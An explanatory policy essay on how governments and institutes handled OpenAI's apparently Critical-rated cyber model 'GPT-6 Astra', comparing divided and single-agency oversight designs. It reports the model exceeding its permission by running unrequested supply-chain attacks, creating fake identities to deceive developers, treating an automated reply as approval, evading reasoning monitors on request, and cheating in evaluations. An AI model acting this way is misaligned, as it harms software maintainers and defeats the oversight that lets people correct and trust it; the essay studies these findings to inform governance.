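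The public first heard about the problem from the press in August 2026, when OpenAI told a news site that Astra might be Critical and that the company was slowing its release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI promised to work with governments and safety institutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in.

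On 1 September OpenAI made the rating official in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI wrote a second test with 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

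OpenAI also judged its own safeguards good enough and released Astra on 3 September. No outside body had to agree. To its credit, the company had paused some training for two weeks, held back a larger training run until 28 August, and kept Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that, when researchers told it to try, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its written reasoning.

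### What the British institute found

AISI tested Astra before its public release but published the findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. The testers ran the model in a simulation, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off, and looked at supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

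Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After the testers clarified the limits in its instructions, it still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

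OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. The company had set traps, based on the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model struggling with a task would attack the systems around the test. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 56% of tests and Astra never did, and it called Astra its most aligned model to date.

Both results could be right, because a model can behave well around one kind of temptation and badly around another. But a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra was clearly the safer model. OpenAI later added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. AISI's result has a weakness too, because Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

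A published finding can still reach very few people. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the system card that OpenAI published with the model already described independent tests with simulated supply-chain attacks and fake identities, which sound like AISI's. Some readers could therefore have known about the tests earlier, but the launch announcement left them out.

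### Who had to know

In its two September posts, OpenAI named no authority that it had to notify, but it had related legal duties. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the training-computation threshold for systemic risk. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office a report on a model's risks. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

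These duties depend on a model's size, release or use, so they would apply whether OpenAI rated Astra Critical or harmless. They do not require anyone to notify the governments of Japan or Kenya.

The closest thing to an international notice was an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). It contains an AI-written summary of a news article and a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry is useful for counting incidents later, but a finance minister would not learn from it that her country's banks should check their defences.

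The results of a second British test reached the authorities much faster. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. On 1 December, AISI announced that Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of the simulated company's research systems in every completed run. Officials had shared the findings with the prime minister before he spoke about AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

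The cyber centre published its advice alongside the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, not days, and to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. The centre also warned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test had no human defenders and that a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended.

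The institute found the facts, and the cyber centre, a separate agency with its own authority, advised people on what to do about them. This is how separation should work, but the advice came almost three months after Astra's release, and the centre wrote it for British organisations.

Nobody had the job of bringing governments together. On 21 September, the 22 leaders asked for an institution that could convene states as models cross capability thresholds, 20 days after OpenAI had announced such a crossing. The closest substitute was King Charles, who met technology executives in September and again on 4 December, when a charity called the Ditchley Foundation published ten principles for responsible AI. A king can bring people together, but he can't require governments to attend or to act afterwards.

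British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify an agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. That would be 14 months after OpenAI's announcement.

### The same model in a divided system

If all the bodies in the table had existed in August 2026, OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator and the testing institute within a few days of first finding evidence that Astra might be Critical. The institute would have tested Astra without its safeguards, as AISI did. Meanwhile an auditor would have checked whether OpenAI had really paused the training it said it had paused, and whether the safeguards it described were running.

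The regulator would then have had two conflicting sets of test results, and would have had to ask why they differed before the release. It might still have allowed the release, since OpenAI's filters are meant to block the behaviour AISI saw. But it could have set a condition, such as a second test with the filters on, and would have had to explain its decision.

The convening body would have needed much less information. The institute could have confirmed to it that Astra had crossed an agreed threshold without revealing how to repeat the attacks. That threshold could not be OpenAI's own definition of "Critical", because a company could then avoid a meeting by changing its definition.

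The World Health Organization does something similar for disease. A country must notify the organisation within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and the director-general can call a committee of experts. These rules don't guarantee speed. The committee on covid met on 22 and 23 January 2020, could not agree, and met again a week later before the director-general declared an emergency.

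The main weakness of dividing the work would be the delay in passing it from one body to the next. If an institute, an auditor, a regulator and a convening body each took two weeks in turn, the process would take eight weeks. OpenAI went from its first public warning to release in less than five. Running the test and the audit at the same time would save two weeks, but the company would still have to wait six. Each body would also need a deadline, or the slowest one would determine the release date.

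### The same model under a single agency

A single international agency would have needed only one notice and one agreement on access. Its staff could have tested Astra, inspected OpenAI's records, set conditions for release and called a meeting of member states without waiting for another organisation. This would be the better design if speed were all that mattered.

But the agency would probably have relied on one set of tests. It would have concluded that Astra was much safer than its predecessor if it had used traps like OpenAI's, and the opposite if it had used simulations like AISI's. Because two organisations ran different tests and neither could overrule the other, the public learned that the answer depended on the test.

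The December result would also have been awkward for the agency, which would have had to announce that Astra, a model it had approved in September, could take over a well-defended network. An honest director would have published the result anyway, but a nervous one would have cited the test's many caveats and asked for another month of work.

The United States is a bigger obstacle to a single agency, which would need American consent to examine an American model. If the US government withdrew that consent, every other country would lose its only assessor. Under a divided system, an auditor inside the company could keep working even if Britain's institute lost access.

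A single agency could reduce some of these problems by giving its testers their own budget, a director with a fixed term and the right to publish without approval. That may well be the best arrangement for one country, especially a small one that can't staff five bodies. Internationally, a divided system has the advantage that much of it already exists, and the missing parts don't all depend on the same governments.

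### Common tests and mutual recognition

Under either design, people in one place have to be able to use findings from another, which to begin with means understanding the test results. AISI reports that giving an agent more computing power during a test changes how capable it appears, and has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Scores are therefore hard to compare unless each tester says which version of the model they used, which safeguards were on, how much computing power the model had, and how they looked for cheating.

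Standards for tests have to allow for new tests, because old ones stop being useful as models improve. TRT Haber reports that AISI had expected to use the Zero Energy test for several months, but the models beat it the first time the institute tested them on it. A shared format for describing tests will probably stay useful longer than any particular test.

If institutes use compatible methods, governments can agree to accept each other's results. They already do this for chemicals. Under an OECD system that began in 1981, member countries accept each other's safety studies if the studies follow agreed methods, so companies don't have to repeat them. The OECD estimates that this saves around €300 million a year. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow a chemical.

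That distinction would suit AI well. Japan could accept AISI's measurements of a model without accepting Britain's view of whether the risk was worth taking. Mutual recognition of whole audits is harder. In computer security, more than 30 countries recognise each other's certificates for secure products under the Common Criteria agreement, but mostly at the lower levels of assurance. Governments still want to check the most sensitive products themselves. They would probably also want to do their own tests of whether a frontier model could attack a power grid, so recognition could start with routine audits and tests.

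### Sharing findings that could help an attacker

Some findings are dangerous both to publish and to keep secret, so a sensible system would share different parts of them with different people. Every government could learn that a model had crossed a threshold. National cyber agencies could learn which kinds of system were exposed. Only the people who maintain a faulty program need the details of the fault. OpenAI said in September that it was disclosing Astra's two new flaws to the maintainers.

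Governments can agree on such rules quickly after an event that frightens them. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By September, states had adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and it took effect in October. A similar treaty for AI is one of the easier ones to imagine because it would not need inspectors or a limit on computing power.

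### A duty to respond

A finding is also easier to ignore if nobody has to reply to it. When the National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the US Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A reply doesn't guarantee action, as the board's long wait for safer trains shows, but when a named official refuses, journalists and legislators have somebody to question.

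Ninety days would be too long for a government to answer findings about a frontier model. It might have a week to answer an urgent warning from its institute, and a month for other findings. It could leave security details out of the published answer. International bodies could likewise ask each member state what it had done about a warning, which would be useful even if some states didn't answer.

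### Countries without laboratories

The leaders who signed the September statement wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". Ho and colleagues propose a Collaborative that would go further and give poorer countries the models themselves, though they warn that many countries also lack the infrastructure and training to use them.

A right to request a test would cost less. Kenya, for instance, could ask the network of institutes to test whether a new model can defraud people who use mobile payments in Kiswahili, and could send its own specialists to help. The institutes would have to answer within a fixed time and share the result with Kenya before publishing it.

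The computing costs don't have to be high. Help Net Security reports that the typical successful attack in AISI's Zero Energy test cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with the newer version. Building the simulated network took far more effort, but once someone has built one that resembles a Kenyan bank's, testing the next model on it should be fairly cheap. Finding the engineers and getting the developer's permission will be harder than paying for the computing.
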